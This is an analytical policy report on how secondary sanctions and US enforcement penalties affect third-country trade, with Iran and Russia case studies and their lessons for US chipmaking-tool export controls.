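Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov (2022), in *The Extraterritorial Effects of Sanctions*, studied complete trade embargoes with a version of the gravity model that also accounts for each country's barriers to trade with everyone else. They estimated that an embargo reduced trade between the target and third countries as much as a 1.33 percent tariff would have. For trade between the target and the country imposing the embargo, the equivalent tariff was 7.55 percent, according to the economists' summary for CEPR, a European research network. The third-country effect, though smaller, still harms the target because it applies to trade with almost the whole world. For Cuba, including this effect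 raised the estimated loss of real income from 1.27 to 1.84 percent.

That average hides a lot of variation. *Identifying and quantifying the extraterritorial effects of sanctions* (Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2024), the published version of the work, found that most countries outside the embargo traded less with Cuba, while its economic allies and its neighbours traded more.

According to Golub, the economist Raul Caruso studied US sanctions from 1960 to 2000 and found that the target's trade with the other G7 countries rose when the sanctions were moderate and fell when they were severe. Severe sanctions probably scare banks and shippers away from the whole country, while moderate ones mostly leave a gap for competitors to fill. The chip controls do not restrict most US trade with China, so Caruso's moderate cases seem the better guide, and they suggest that suppliers in other countries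 would replace lost US sales.

The number of countries imposing sanctions may also matter. *Back to Sender* (Gammadigbe, 2025), which covers 191 countries from 1960 to 2021, finds that sanctions reduce the target's exports to third countries until about 97 countries have joined. Beyond that point the exports recover, but only if the target is a developed economy. Because this finding concerns the target's exports rather than its imports, it provides little evidence about machines reaching Chinese fabs.

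### Controlled goods

An ally that sells more wheat or cars to a sanctioned country may still hold back the goods Washington cares about most. To test this, Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, matched the list of dual-use goods to customs categories and measured third parties' exports of them after the Cold War. The study covered only sanctions that made such sales sensitive, for example those over nuclear proliferation, terrorism, military aggression or human rights abuses. Third parties exported fewer dual-use goods to states under these sanctions.

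Peterson offers two explanations, which can both be true. Foreign governments may enforce their own export controls more strictly because they do not want Washington to see them undermining its policy. Foreign companies may also decide that the sales have become too risky or expensive. The first explanation is close to what is called alignment in this debate, although it involves enforcing existing law rather than passing new law. The second is compliance. Trade totals cannot separate the two, because a refused licence and a declined order both appear as a missing shipment.

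Zeng and Peterson (2025), in *Alliances, state preferences, and trade networks*, used data for 1997 to 2015 and found that US allies exported more controlled dual-use goods than non-allies did to countries not under US sanctions. Allies exported no more than non-allies did to countries under US sanctions.

That finding could arise in more than one way. Suppose an ally normally sells $150 million of controlled goods to a country and a non-ally sells $100 million. If sanctions reduce both to $80 million, the gap closes because the ally has given up $70 million in sales and the non-ally only $20 million. The gap would also close if the ally kept selling $150 million and the non-ally caught up. Peterson's earlier finding that third-party exports fell overall makes the first explanation more likely, though some non-allies may still have filled part of the gap.

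Zeng (2021), in *Dual-Use Export Control and US Allies' Sanctions-Busting Behavior*, had reported a stronger result four years earlier. He argued that allies have more opportunity to sell controlled goods because Washington trusts them and because they are closer to the centre of the trade in those goods. After he adjusted for that opportunity, allies exported less than other countries to states under US sanctions, whereas the later finding was that they exported no more. The difference suggests that the estimated size of allied restraint depends on what the model adjusts for. Both results contradict the idea that allies rush to replace American suppliers of controlled goods.

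### What penalties do to trade

The studies discussed so far cover the sanctions themselves, and none measures whether Washington threatened or punished third parties. Early and Peterson did so by compiling the penalties that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control imposed between 2003 and 2015. The sums became large towards the end of that period, when the office collected about $1.2 billion in 2014 and $600 million in 2015 (Early 2016).

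Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, first examined American companies. They expected US trade with sanctioned states to fall after the office penalised violators, and to fall further when penalties were more frequent or severe. They also expected penalties on foreign companies to reduce this trade. Their results supported the general claim that enforcement reduces US trade with sanctioned states.

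Early and Peterson's next study, *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2024), is more relevant to secondary penalties because it covers trade between countries other than the United States. The study found that American penalties were associated with significant declines in trade between third parties and sanctioned states, even when the penalized company came from neither country. For example, a fine on a French bank might be followed by a drop in trade between Germany and Sudan.

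Early and Peterson take this decline as a sign of over-compliance. The explanation is plausible, since a fine on one bank raises every other bank's estimate of p, the chance of being punished in the compliance inequality. But trade totals do not distinguish lawful sales from forbidden ones, so some of the decline may be ordinary deterrence.

Other events may also explain some of the decline in trade. The United States imposed heavier penalties in years when it was also tightening sanctions, and in 2012 the European Union cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments. Trade would have fallen in those years even if nobody had paid a fine. The timing of bank withdrawals from Iran and the monthly figures around the 2023 threat to banks that dealt with Russia are better tests of whether the threat itself caused the decline.

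If the effect is real, Washington would not need to punish every chip toolmaker, because one credible case could change what the others do. However, it would have little control over how much business they dropped. A Japanese supplier might stop servicing machines in Chinese fabs that make ordinary car chips, which Washington has chosen to leave alone, and the Japanese government would then have a grievance.

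### Why the findings differ

Most of the apparent contradictions about allies disappear once the studies are sorted by the goods and years they cover.

| Goods | Years | Allies' trade with states under US sanctions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods | 1950–1990 | Allies more likely to become sanctions busters | Early |
| All goods | 1950–1991 | No higher than allies' normal trade | Golub |
| All goods | 1992–2006 | Well above normal, in exports only | Golub |
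| Controlled dual-use goods | 1997–2015 | No higher than that of non-allies | Zeng and Peterson |

Early and Golub studied much the same Cold War history but reached different results, probably because American allies already traded heavily with many of the countries that were later sanctioned, and only Golub's model subtracts that trade. Golub's result deserves more weight for this period. The two broadly agree on the years after 1991.

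The type of goods probably explains why Zeng and Peterson found no extra allied exports. The date alone cannot explain it, because their sample overlaps with Golub's later one. Governments already require licences for dual-use exports, so an ally that wants to cooperate only has to refuse more applications. To stop sales of ordinary goods, it would have to pass a new law and defend it against its own exporters. Dual-use sales also tend to be a small part of total trade, so they are politically easier to give up.

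The period studied may still have contributed, because the heaviest Treasury penalties came after Golub's data end. Zeng and Peterson's results might reflect allied companies' fear of those penalties as much as the nature of the goods.

The disputed chipmaking tools fall between dual-use and ordinary goods. The dual-use results suggest that allied governments will refuse licences for the advanced machines they already control. Servicing and the less advanced machines they left unrestricted were legally closer to ordinary goods, which Golub found allies sold more of. If allied governments extended their own licensing to these, they would move into the dual-use category, where allies have been restrained. This supports asking those governments to do so, but it doesn't show how Washington could get them to agree.

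### How far the results apply to chips

These findings are all correlations. The United States does not choose its targets at random, and Wei's model implies that it avoids imposing sanctions when a third party would undermine them for political reasons. If so, the data overrepresent fairly cooperative third parties, and the studies may overstate how cooperative third parties would be in other cases. The penalties are also selective. According to War on the Rocks, the Treasury's office concentrated on Cuba, Iran and Sudan under President Bush and on Iran and Sudan under President Obama, and it rarely acted in cases involving North Korea. Banks lose very little by over-complying with sanctions on Sudan.

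Most sanctions fall on developing countries with small markets, so China is much larger than the typical target. In Golub's later sample, allies did more than 10 percent of their trade with the target in only 0.4 percent of observations. Japan and South Korea each do more than 10 percent of their trade with China. Early's argument and Golub's estimates both imply that allies show less restraint the more they depend on trade with the target, so an average over small targets probably overstates how easy allies would be to persuade over China.

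The data also end too early. Golub's end in 2006, and Early and Peterson's and Zeng and Peterson's both end in 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, observes that export controls reduce exports less than they did in the 1990s and that the United States now has a monopoly on far fewer technologies. But the rules that extend American law to foreign-made chipmaking tools are also newer than these samples, so the studies may underestimate American leverage over toolmakers.

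Finally, the international customs code for chipmaking machines covers both DUV immersion machines and older, much less capable ones, so a country's exports in that category could fall while its most sensitive sales rose. Smuggling also distorts the figures. If a trader ships a machine to Malaysia and then sends it on to China, it counts as a sale to Malaysia, so recorded exports to China can fall without any change in what arrives there.

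## Iran: what foreign banks and companies did under threat

Washington has twice threatened to shut foreign banks and companies out of the American market for dealing with Iran, first between 2010 and 2013 and again from 2018. Both times it wanted to cut Iran's oil income until Tehran accepted tighter limits on its nuclear programme, and it relied mostly on foreigners' need for dollars. The European Union joined the first campaign with its own sanctions, but opposed the second and forbade European companies to comply. Comparing the two gives a rough test of how much allied support matters, though Iran's economy and the oil market also changed in between.

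### 2010–2013: allied governments agreed

A US law signed in July 2010 let the Treasury close the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handled significant business for blacklisted Iranian banks. A second law, signed at the end of 2011, extended the threat to foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected most of the country's oil money.

Countries could avoid the second law's penalties on their banks by buying less Iranian oil. Every 180 days the State Department reviewed each buyer and exempted the banks of countries that had "significantly reduced" their purchases. The law set no minimum reduction. A South Korean bank could therefore keep paying for Iranian oil only while South Korea as a whole kept reducing its purchases. By the end of June 2012 Washington had exempted 20 buyers, including China, India and Japan. From February 2013 the buyer's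 bank also had to keep the payments in a local account, and Iran could spend the money mainly on that country's goods.

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Roughly two-fifths of the drop came from the EU, which had been buying about 600,000 barrels a day and banned Iranian oil from July 2012. Much of the rest came from Asian buyers whose governments had no embargo but wanted to keep their exemptions from US sanctions. China's purchases fell by about a fifth in 2012.

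Chinese manufacturers could have replaced the European companies that left, but at first they sold less to Iran too. China's exports to Iran, the largest part of which is machinery and electrical equipment, fell from about $14.8 billion in 2011 to $11.6 billion in 2012. They then rose to about $24 billion in 2014, after an interim nuclear agreement had eased the pressure. The rule that kept cash from Tehran also helped Chinese exporters, because Iran could spend the oil money it held in Chinese accounts on little except Chinese goods.

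Washington cut off only two foreign banks under the 2010 law, one Iraqi and one Chinese, which fits Drezner's point that successful threats rarely have to be carried out. The Chinese bank, Bank of Kunlun, belonged to the state oil company China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC). According to The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, Beijing routed Iranian business through Kunlun to shield its biggest banks. Once a bank has lost dollar access, threatening to cut it off has little further effect.

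In *Provocative, but Effective?*, a comparison of three transatlantic disputes, Lee argues that the EU goes along with American penalties when it and the United States see the target as a similar threat and when defiance would cost more than the trade is worth. Both conditions held in 2012. In 2018 defiance would still have been costly, but European governments thought the 2015 nuclear deal was containing the threat, and they opposed the penalties. Lee's argument concerns governments, and companies complied in 2018 even though their governments objected.

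### The BNP Paribas fine

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States to moving money through New York for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its entire profit for 2013, and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments for a year. President Hollande had written to Obama on the bank's behalf.

This penalty fell under ordinary American law, not secondary sanctions, because the payments had passed through American banks. A bank that handled Iranian business only in euros would not have committed the same offence, but few boards wanted to risk losing access to dollars by relying on that distinction.

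The fine came too late to explain the drop in trade between 2010 and 2013, although smaller settlements, such as the $619 million that the Dutch bank ING paid in 2012, may have contributed. The fine's influence is easier to see after January 2016, when the large European banks stayed away even though the United States and the EU had lifted their nuclear sanctions. Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London that May to assure them that legitimate business was safe. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's sanctions policy, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC would not take on new Iranian business.

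### 2018–2019: allied governments objected

President Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and gave foreign companies up to 180 days to wind down their Iranian business. Britain, France and Germany asked him to exempt their companies, and he refused.

The French oil company Total had signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of South Pars, a giant gas field. Eight days after Trump's announcement, it said it would leave the project unless Washington granted a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, and the company had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States, while it had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. CNPC, a Chinese state company, took over Total's share but also withdrew in 2019.

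The carmaker PSA, which owned Peugeot and sold no cars in the United States, also suspended its Iranian ventures, which brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue. When the Treasury revoked Airbus's licences, the company had delivered only three of the hundred aircraft that Iran Air had ordered. Airbus needed the licences because American parts made up more than 10 percent of each plane, the de minimis threshold for Iran.

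SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network, expelled Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it. It suspended several of them again in November 2018, this time without an EU requirement, after the US Treasury warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. The EU also asked its lending arm, the European Investment Bank, to finance projects in Iran, but the bank's president declined because the bank raised money on American markets.

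| | 2010–2013 | 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| EU policy | Own embargo on Iranian oil | Opposed the sanctions |
| EU exports to Iran | €10.5bn (2011) to €5.4bn (2013) | €10.8bn (2017) to €4.5bn (2019) |
| EU imports from Iran | €17.3bn to €0.8bn | €10.1bn to €0.7bn |
| Iran's oil exports, barrels a day | 2.5 million to 1.1 million | 2.5 million to about 0.5 million or less |

European exports to Iran fell by about half when the EU supported US sanctions and by nearly 60 percent when it opposed them. Some of the second fall reflects Iran's recession and currency collapse, which left Iranians less able to buy imports, but the sanctions helped cause both. For large companies, at least, the American threat was enough to deter trade without their governments' support.

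### Blocking law, court ruling and payment channel

In August 2018 the EU updated its blocking law, which dates from a 1996 dispute over Cuba, to cover the new American sanctions on Iran. The law forbids companies to comply with the sanctions. According to Lee, it also bars European courts from recognising American judgments based on them and lets companies sue to recover their losses. Member states set the fines, and Germany's maximum was €500,000. A company could ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage it. The Commission gave permission to Clearstream, a German securities depository that held assets for an Iranian-owned company.

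Companies could also leave without giving a reason. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank that Washington had just blacklisted. Telekom's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end a contract without explanation, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court added that before reviving a contract, national judges must weigh the losses the company would risk, and may consider whether it had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. The ruling made leaving without explanation legally riskier, but companies with the most to lose in America still had a strong defence.

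Britain, France and Germany also tried to remove the need for dollars. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would match payments so that no money had to cross Iran's border. If a German company sold €1 million of medicine to Iran and an Italian company bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and an Iranian counterpart would handle the payment between the two Iranian companies. The method works only if trade runs in both directions. Once European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil, Europeans owed Iran hardly any money that could be used to pay European exporters. The founders also began with food and medicine, which the American sanctions already allowed. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023.

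### Why companies obeyed Washington

Total is the most lopsided case of the inequality from the theory section. If it complied, it would give up the future profit on one gas project (R), and the further harm (r) was at worst a modest fine. It stood to lose its financing if it refused. France could not offer a replacement, because no French or European institution could supply dollar banking on that scale without depending on American banks itself. The threat was also believable, because punishing a French oil company would have done Americans little harm and prosecutors had already collected billions from European banks.

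PSA's case shows that a company can be exposed to US penalties without selling anything to Americans. It relied on banks, insurers and parts suppliers that needed the American market.

Preble and Early (2018) predicted most of this a month after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal. They thought a blocking law could help by turning a law-enforcement matter into a diplomatic dispute, but concluded that large, risk-averse companies would still do best to obey both their own government and Washington. They also warned that the penalties might push smaller companies towards grey markets.

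### How Iran's oil found other buyers

| Year | Iran's oil exports, million barrels a day (approximate) | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | China, EU, Japan, India, South Korea |
| 2013 | 1.1 | China, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
| 2017 | 2.5 | China, India, EU, South Korea, Turkey |
| 2020 | 0.5 or less | China |
| 2023 | 1.3 | China |
| 2025 | 1.5 | China, about 90 percent |

In the second round, Washington exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil, then ended every exemption in May 2019. Exports collapsed, then regained about two-fifths of the lost volume by 2023 and about half by 2025. Estimates after 2018 come from tanker tracking and vary a good deal because sellers disguise the cargoes, but the direction is clear.

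China's big state oil companies had largely stopped buying Iranian oil, and Fortune's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) notes that Chinese customs data record no Iranian shipments for several years. Private refineries, known as teapots, bought the oil instead, at a discount. They hold about a quarter of China's refining capacity, according to L'Orient Today, and typically depend less on American finance than the state refiners do. Washington can take almost nothing away from a refinery that sells its petrol in Shandong and pays for crude in yuan.

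In 2025 the US Treasury began blacklisting Chinese refineries. The first four were private companies, and some had trouble getting crude and had to sell their products under other names. S&P Global later reported that other refiners were preparing for sanctions by registering new companies and opening separate bank accounts. The blacklisting made business harder for refiners, but China still took most of Iran's oil exports. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran continued to export oil. Caves and Lincy (2025), in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*, had expected the UN sanctions to have less effect in practice than on paper, because China and Russia would probably reject them.

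Washington has been more cautious with larger targets. In September 2019 it blacklisted a tanker subsidiary of the Chinese state shipping group COSCO. Freight rates jumped around the world, and Washington lifted the sanctions four months later.

### China orders companies to ignore the sanctions

Some insulated buyers are large. In April 2026 the Treasury blacklisted the Dalian refinery of Hengli Petrochemical, a far bigger company than its earlier targets. Hengli denies trading with Iran and says it pays in yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Hengli's parent group employs over 300,000 people and earns more than $100 billion a year. The Treasury and shipping brokers cited there trace at least five million barrels of Iranian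 oil to Hengli since 2023. That is less than four days of Iran's exports, so either the tracing caught only a fraction of the oil or Hengli matters less to Iran than its size suggests.

On 2 May 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce forbade anyone under its authority to recognise or comply with the sanctions on Hengli and the four earlier refineries. It was the first order under blocking rules that China adopted in 2021. Companies that disobey face warnings and fines, and anyone who causes a Chinese company losses by applying the sanctions can be sued, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026). As in Europe, companies can apply for an exemption. Squire Patton Boggs says the order binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but not foreign citizens in China, while Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction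 Regulations* (2026) says it binds foreign citizens too. Days after the order, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that anyone who followed it could lose access to the American financial system.

Shortly before the order, China's bank regulator told the largest banks to pause new loans to the five refineries without calling in existing ones, according to The Edge Singapore. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it, as The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026) notes. But China's big state banks have complied with earlier American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which makes it more plausible. The Treasury had also just warned two Chinese banks by letter. If the report is right, Beijing defended the refineries in public while protecting its most exposed banks, much as it had done with Kunlun.

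Washington, too, held back from penalizing major Chinese firms. In August 2026 Trump threatened any country whose banks or businesses gave Iran a "lifeline". *Trump's Economic D-Day Threatens Everyone Except China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked whether that included China, he said such conversations were best held in private. The list that followed named more than a dozen small Chinese and Hong Kong companies but no major refinery or bank, according to *China pushes back on Prez's 'economic D-Day' Iran sanctions* (Cadell, 2026). Beijing warned of retaliation if the penalties widened, a month before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

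### The blockade

Iran's oil exports have since fallen to almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about secondary penalties, because the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 and began blockading its ports in April. Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that it reimposed the blockade on 13 July after a short-lived interim deal. Tanker trackers saw no crude loaded in September or October, according to gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026). Gornall (2026), in *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*, puts the September flow at about a third of the 2025 level, perhaps because oil loaded earlier was still reaching buyers.

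The US naval blockade stopped Iran's crude exports within weeks, which years of threats to refiners had failed to do. Some cooking gas and jet fuel still got out on ships that hid their movements, according to Arab News' *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (2026). Iran shipped more oil during the interim deal, but sales were slow because the teapot refiners had found cheaper crude from Iraq, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). The teapots had been buying Iranian oil for the discount, and they switched faster for a lower price than they had under blacklisting.

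### What carries over to chips

ASML and Tokyo Electron resemble Total far more than they resemble a Shandong refinery, because they are large, easy to watch and dependent on American components. The Iran record suggests that such companies can obey a credible threat even when their own governments object and have outlawed compliance. It also suggests that compliance can outlast the threat, since European banks avoided Iran for years after the sanctions were lifted.

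But Total and PSA gave up very little, whereas leaving China would cost ASML more than a quarter of its revenue. No large company in either Iran round gave up a market that provided so much of its revenue. Washington would also find it harder to punish ASML than Total. Washington's retreat over COSCO and its reluctance to sanction a big Chinese bank better indicate how it might act when a penalty would hurt Americans or provoke a strong rival.

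Whether other companies can replace those that withdraw depends on the product. Dozens of refineries can process Iranian crude, but only ASML and Nikon make DUV immersion machines, so no company insulated from American penalties is waiting to sell new ones. Small traders can more easily handle AI chips, spare parts and second-hand tools. Caves and Lincy make a similar distinction for Iran: oil needs a limited number of tankers, which officials can target, while a box of transistors is hard to trace in the Chinese market. If toolmakers stopped servicing machines, local repair companies with no American business would have the same opportunity that China's small "teapot" refineries had in oil, although they would need skills and parts that a refinery buying crude does not.

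China's May blocking order raises the cost of complying for companies that work inside China, but it covers only five refineries. Foreign toolmakers maintain machines in China partly through local subsidiaries, which such orders can bind. If Beijing issued one against American chip rules, a toolmaker that recalled its engineers could face fines and damages claims in China, on top of its lost sales.

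## Russia: trade data before and after the 2023 threat to foreign banks

The campaigns against Iran mixed threats with embargoes, negotiations and finally a blockade, so the effect of the threats alone is hard to isolate. Russia allows a cleaner test because Western governments had restricted exports to it for almost two years before Washington threatened the foreign banks that handled the payments, on 22 December 2023. If the threat worked, Russia's trade with countries that had not joined the sanctions should have fallen soon afterwards, and trade in goods for making weapons should have fallen most.

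### What Executive Order 14114 changed

Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks* (2024) explains that President Biden's order threatened the dollar accounts of foreign banks that handled significant business for people and companies already on the American blacklist, which had been risky before. It also created a new risk for banks that handled any significant transaction, or provided any service, involving Russia's "military-industrial base", even if nobody in the deal was on the blacklist. The Treasury published a list of goods that would count, including certain machine tools, bearings, optical systems and electronic test equipment.

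Checking customers' names against the blacklist was therefore no longer enough. If a Turkish trader bought bearings and resold them to a Russian factory, the trader's Turkish bank risked sanctions even if every payment was in lira or yuan. The Treasury said it would consider a transaction's size and frequency, any deception, and how much the bank's managers knew. It set no minimum size for services.

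*OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons* (Fernandez and Caballero, 2024) reports that on 12 June 2024 the Treasury extended its definition of Russia's "military-industrial base" to everyone blacklisted under its main Russia order. That group includes most of Russia's large banks. According to Seward & Kissel's *OFAC Issues New Wave of Russia Sanctions*, a foreign bank from then on took a risk by providing any service to those banks, whatever the payment was for.

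### Russia's suppliers before the order

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a common list of the 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons makers, from processors and radio parts to bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Officials often call these battlefield goods. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks Russia's imports of them. After the invasion of February 2022, direct sales from sanctioning countries almost vanished, and Russia's total imports of these goods fell to well under half of their earlier level. Chinese sales recovered in late 2022. China's share of these imports rose from between 25 and 30 percent before the war to around 75 percent, and it has stayed there.

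Older estimates from the same school suggest that the export controls had much less effect. In January 2024 its researchers put Russia's imports of goods needed for its military at $8.77 billion for the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Trade in the Shadows* (2024). *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also put these imports close to their pre-invasion level.

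Differences between the data sources probably explain most of the gap. Until 2023, researchers could get detailed Russian customs records through unofficial channels. Those records are no longer complete, so the newer series adds up what other countries say they exported to Russia. Risinger and colleagues compared the two and found that exporters, apparently including China and Hong Kong, report considerably less than Russia receives. For the years when both exist, the Russian records are the better guide to how much arrived. On that evidence, by the end of 2023 the controls had mainly changed the route goods took to Russia, which was the problem the order was meant to fix.

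Local companies in neutral countries did most of the rerouting. Haishi Li and colleagues used shipping records from 2021 to 2023 to compare products on American control lists with uncontrolled products, before and after the sanctions began. CUHK Business School's *Why some firms comply with sanctions but others don't* describes the data. According to a Cato Institute brief on the results, subsidiaries of Western multinationals in neutral countries such as India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Mexico cut their exports of controlled products to Russia by 34 percent relative to uncontrolled ones. Local companies raised theirs by 36 percent, and multinationals based in countries outside the sanctions by 6 percent. For every $100 of net increase from countries outside the sanctions, local companies added $145 and Western multinationals took away $51.

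The local companies that sold a lot to sanctioning countries reduced their sales of controlled products to Russia, while those that bought a lot from sanctioning countries increased theirs. The first result fits the inequality from the theory section, because a company with Western customers has business to lose and sometimes assets that a Western court can reach. The second weakens the case for controlling foreign companies through their American inputs, because the United States claimed jurisdiction over many of these goods and the companies sold them anyway.

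However, many of these buyers were resellers. Local companies that imported Western products and exported the same products to Russia accounted for 69 percent of the total increase. A reseller only trades Western goods, so if Washington blacklists the company, its owner can register another. ASML could not do this, because it builds machines under its own name and around specialised American components. The finding is therefore more relevant to distributors of AI chips than to toolmakers.

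According to the Cato brief, Li and colleagues also estimated that Russia's imports of controlled products, which fell by 22 percent, would have fallen by 76 percent if companies based in neutral countries had complied as well as Western multinationals did. The business school gives 60 percent for what appears to be the same calculation, which would still be nearly three times the actual fall.

### Why Washington turned to the banks

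Export controls had had little effect on trade between Russia and neutral countries, but there was reason to think payments were more vulnerable. *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, by the economists Jiao and Wei, uses records of individual Russian shipments to separate the effects of trade sanctions from those of financial sanctions. The EU cut seven Russian banks off from the SWIFT messaging network in March 2022 and three more in June. Many Western banks also left Russia, although their governments had not told them to.

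Jiao and Wei found that Western trade sanctions did not reduce Russia's trade with non-Western countries and pushed trade towards China and India. The financial measures reduced trade with both Western and non-Western countries. The first SWIFT round cut Russian imports from the EU and the United States by 24 percent, on top of the effect of export controls, and the second cut them by 37 percent. The departure of Western banks cut them by 49 percent. Chinese exports to Russia fell by less than 5 percent after the first round. Most of the decline came from Russian companies giving up foreign trade altogether, and the number of importers fell by 13 percent after the second round.

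The effect on non-Western trade was weaker because Russian companies and their suppliers switched to other currencies, chiefly the Chinese yuan. Biden's order directly targeted this workaround, since a Chinese bank could now lose its dollar accounts over a yuan payment to or from a Russian bank.

### Banks refuse payments, and trade dips

Large banks in China, Turkey and other countries began refusing Russian payments at the end of 2023, and refusals were widespread by early 2024. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that the refusals also affected ordinary purchases, and that much of the Chinese cargo that buyers had not prepaid got stuck. The banks' refusals are a direct example of the kind of over-compliance that Early and Peterson inferred from trade totals.

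China's average monthly shipments to Russia were 14 percent lower in the first half of 2024 than in the second half of 2023, with electronics down 18 percent and machinery down 10 percent, according to the analysis site Re:Russia (2024). Turkey's exports to Russia fell 28 percent year on year in the first half of 2024, to $4.16 billion, according to Turkish statistics reported in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*.

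The fall did not last in China's case. June shipments pointed to a recovery, which Re:Russia attributed to importers moving their payments to smaller Chinese banks with little to fear from American sanctions. Chinese customs figures show that exports to Russia in 2024 were about 4 percent higher than in 2023. According to OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024), a commentary from a Polish government-funded institute, Russia's imports from all countries fell by only about 8 percent in the first eight months of 2024, although goods cost more and took longer to arrive.

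For battlefield goods the monthly record is patchy.

| Exporter | Goods | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| India | Electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | $1m–10m a month in 2023; $69m in June 2024; $137m in August; $7m in September |
| Malaysia | Bearings, optical and other mechanical parts | Peak of $20m in August 2024; under $1m in most months of 2025 |
| Thailand | All battlefield goods | Record $32m in February 2025, the last month reported |
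| Hong Kong | All battlefield goods | Share of Russia's imports roughly unchanged during the war |
| Kazakhstan | All battlefield goods | No figures after February 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | All battlefield goods | About 5 percent of Russia's imports in 2023; no product-level figures published |

India gives the clearest sign that a threat can change behaviour, but the timing makes it hard to credit the order itself. Indian sales took off in early 2024, just after Biden signed it. In July, the Treasury's deputy secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members. Sales still rose in August, perhaps because earlier orders were being shipped, and then fell by 95 percent in a month. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall to the threat of secondary sanctions, but think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also contributed.

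Indian banks apparently saw the general threat as remote until an official addressed them by name. That should matter for chips, because Washington would be dealing with a handful of toolmakers and could write to each one. But some buyers may have switched to Thailand, whose sales reached a record $32 million five months after India's collapsed, although that would replace only part of India's August total.

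### Other explanations for the dip

The rouble's exchange rate changed at the same time as the banks' behaviour. Russian imports were high in 2023, fell from the end of that year and recovered from mid-2024. Re:Russia found that this pattern largely followed the exchange rate. A weaker rouble raises the price of foreign goods, so imports would probably have dipped somewhat even without the order threatening foreign banks. Russia's central bank also kept interest rates at 16 percent or more, which made it expensive to finance imports.

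Part of the 14 percent drop is also likely to be seasonal, because Chinese factories close for the lunar new year in January or February and shipments usually run higher in the second half of the year. Turkey's 28 percent fall is measured between the same months of two years, which avoids this problem.

Banks refused payments for ordinary goods such as furniture as well as for goods the threat covered, such as bearings. Researchers therefore cannot separate the threat's effect from such shocks by comparing the two groups. The widening of the threat in June 2024 should have cut Russian imports further, but they recovered from about that time. This suggests that the banks most sensitive to the threat had already stopped handling Russian payments by June, and that the widening had little effect on the banks that replaced them.

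The threat may also have distorted the figures. Governments of countries that export to Russia have a motive to hide the trade once Washington penalises it, so a fall in reported exports may partly reflect underreporting. According to Atradius, a credit insurer, traders can also declare a controlled product under a neighbouring customs code, and goods officially bound for Central Asia can disappear while crossing Russia. Trade through the Emirates and Kazakhstan, two of the most important routes, cannot be compared before and after the order.

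### The prices Russia paid

Prices offer another view, because a supplier who runs a risk should charge for it. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the next edition of the Kyiv tracker, calculate a mark-up for each type of battlefield good:

mark-up = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

By 2025 Russia was paying China around four times what China's other customers paid, a mark-up of around 300 percent. Across all suppliers, Russia's mark-up over the world market price was below 50 percent for most of the war.

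Both figures can be right because they compare Russia's prices with different baselines. If China sold a part to most customers for $5 and to Russia for $20, while the average world price was $15, Russia would pay 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 33 percent more than the world price. Russia also buys some goods from other suppliers at a discount, which lowers the overall figure.

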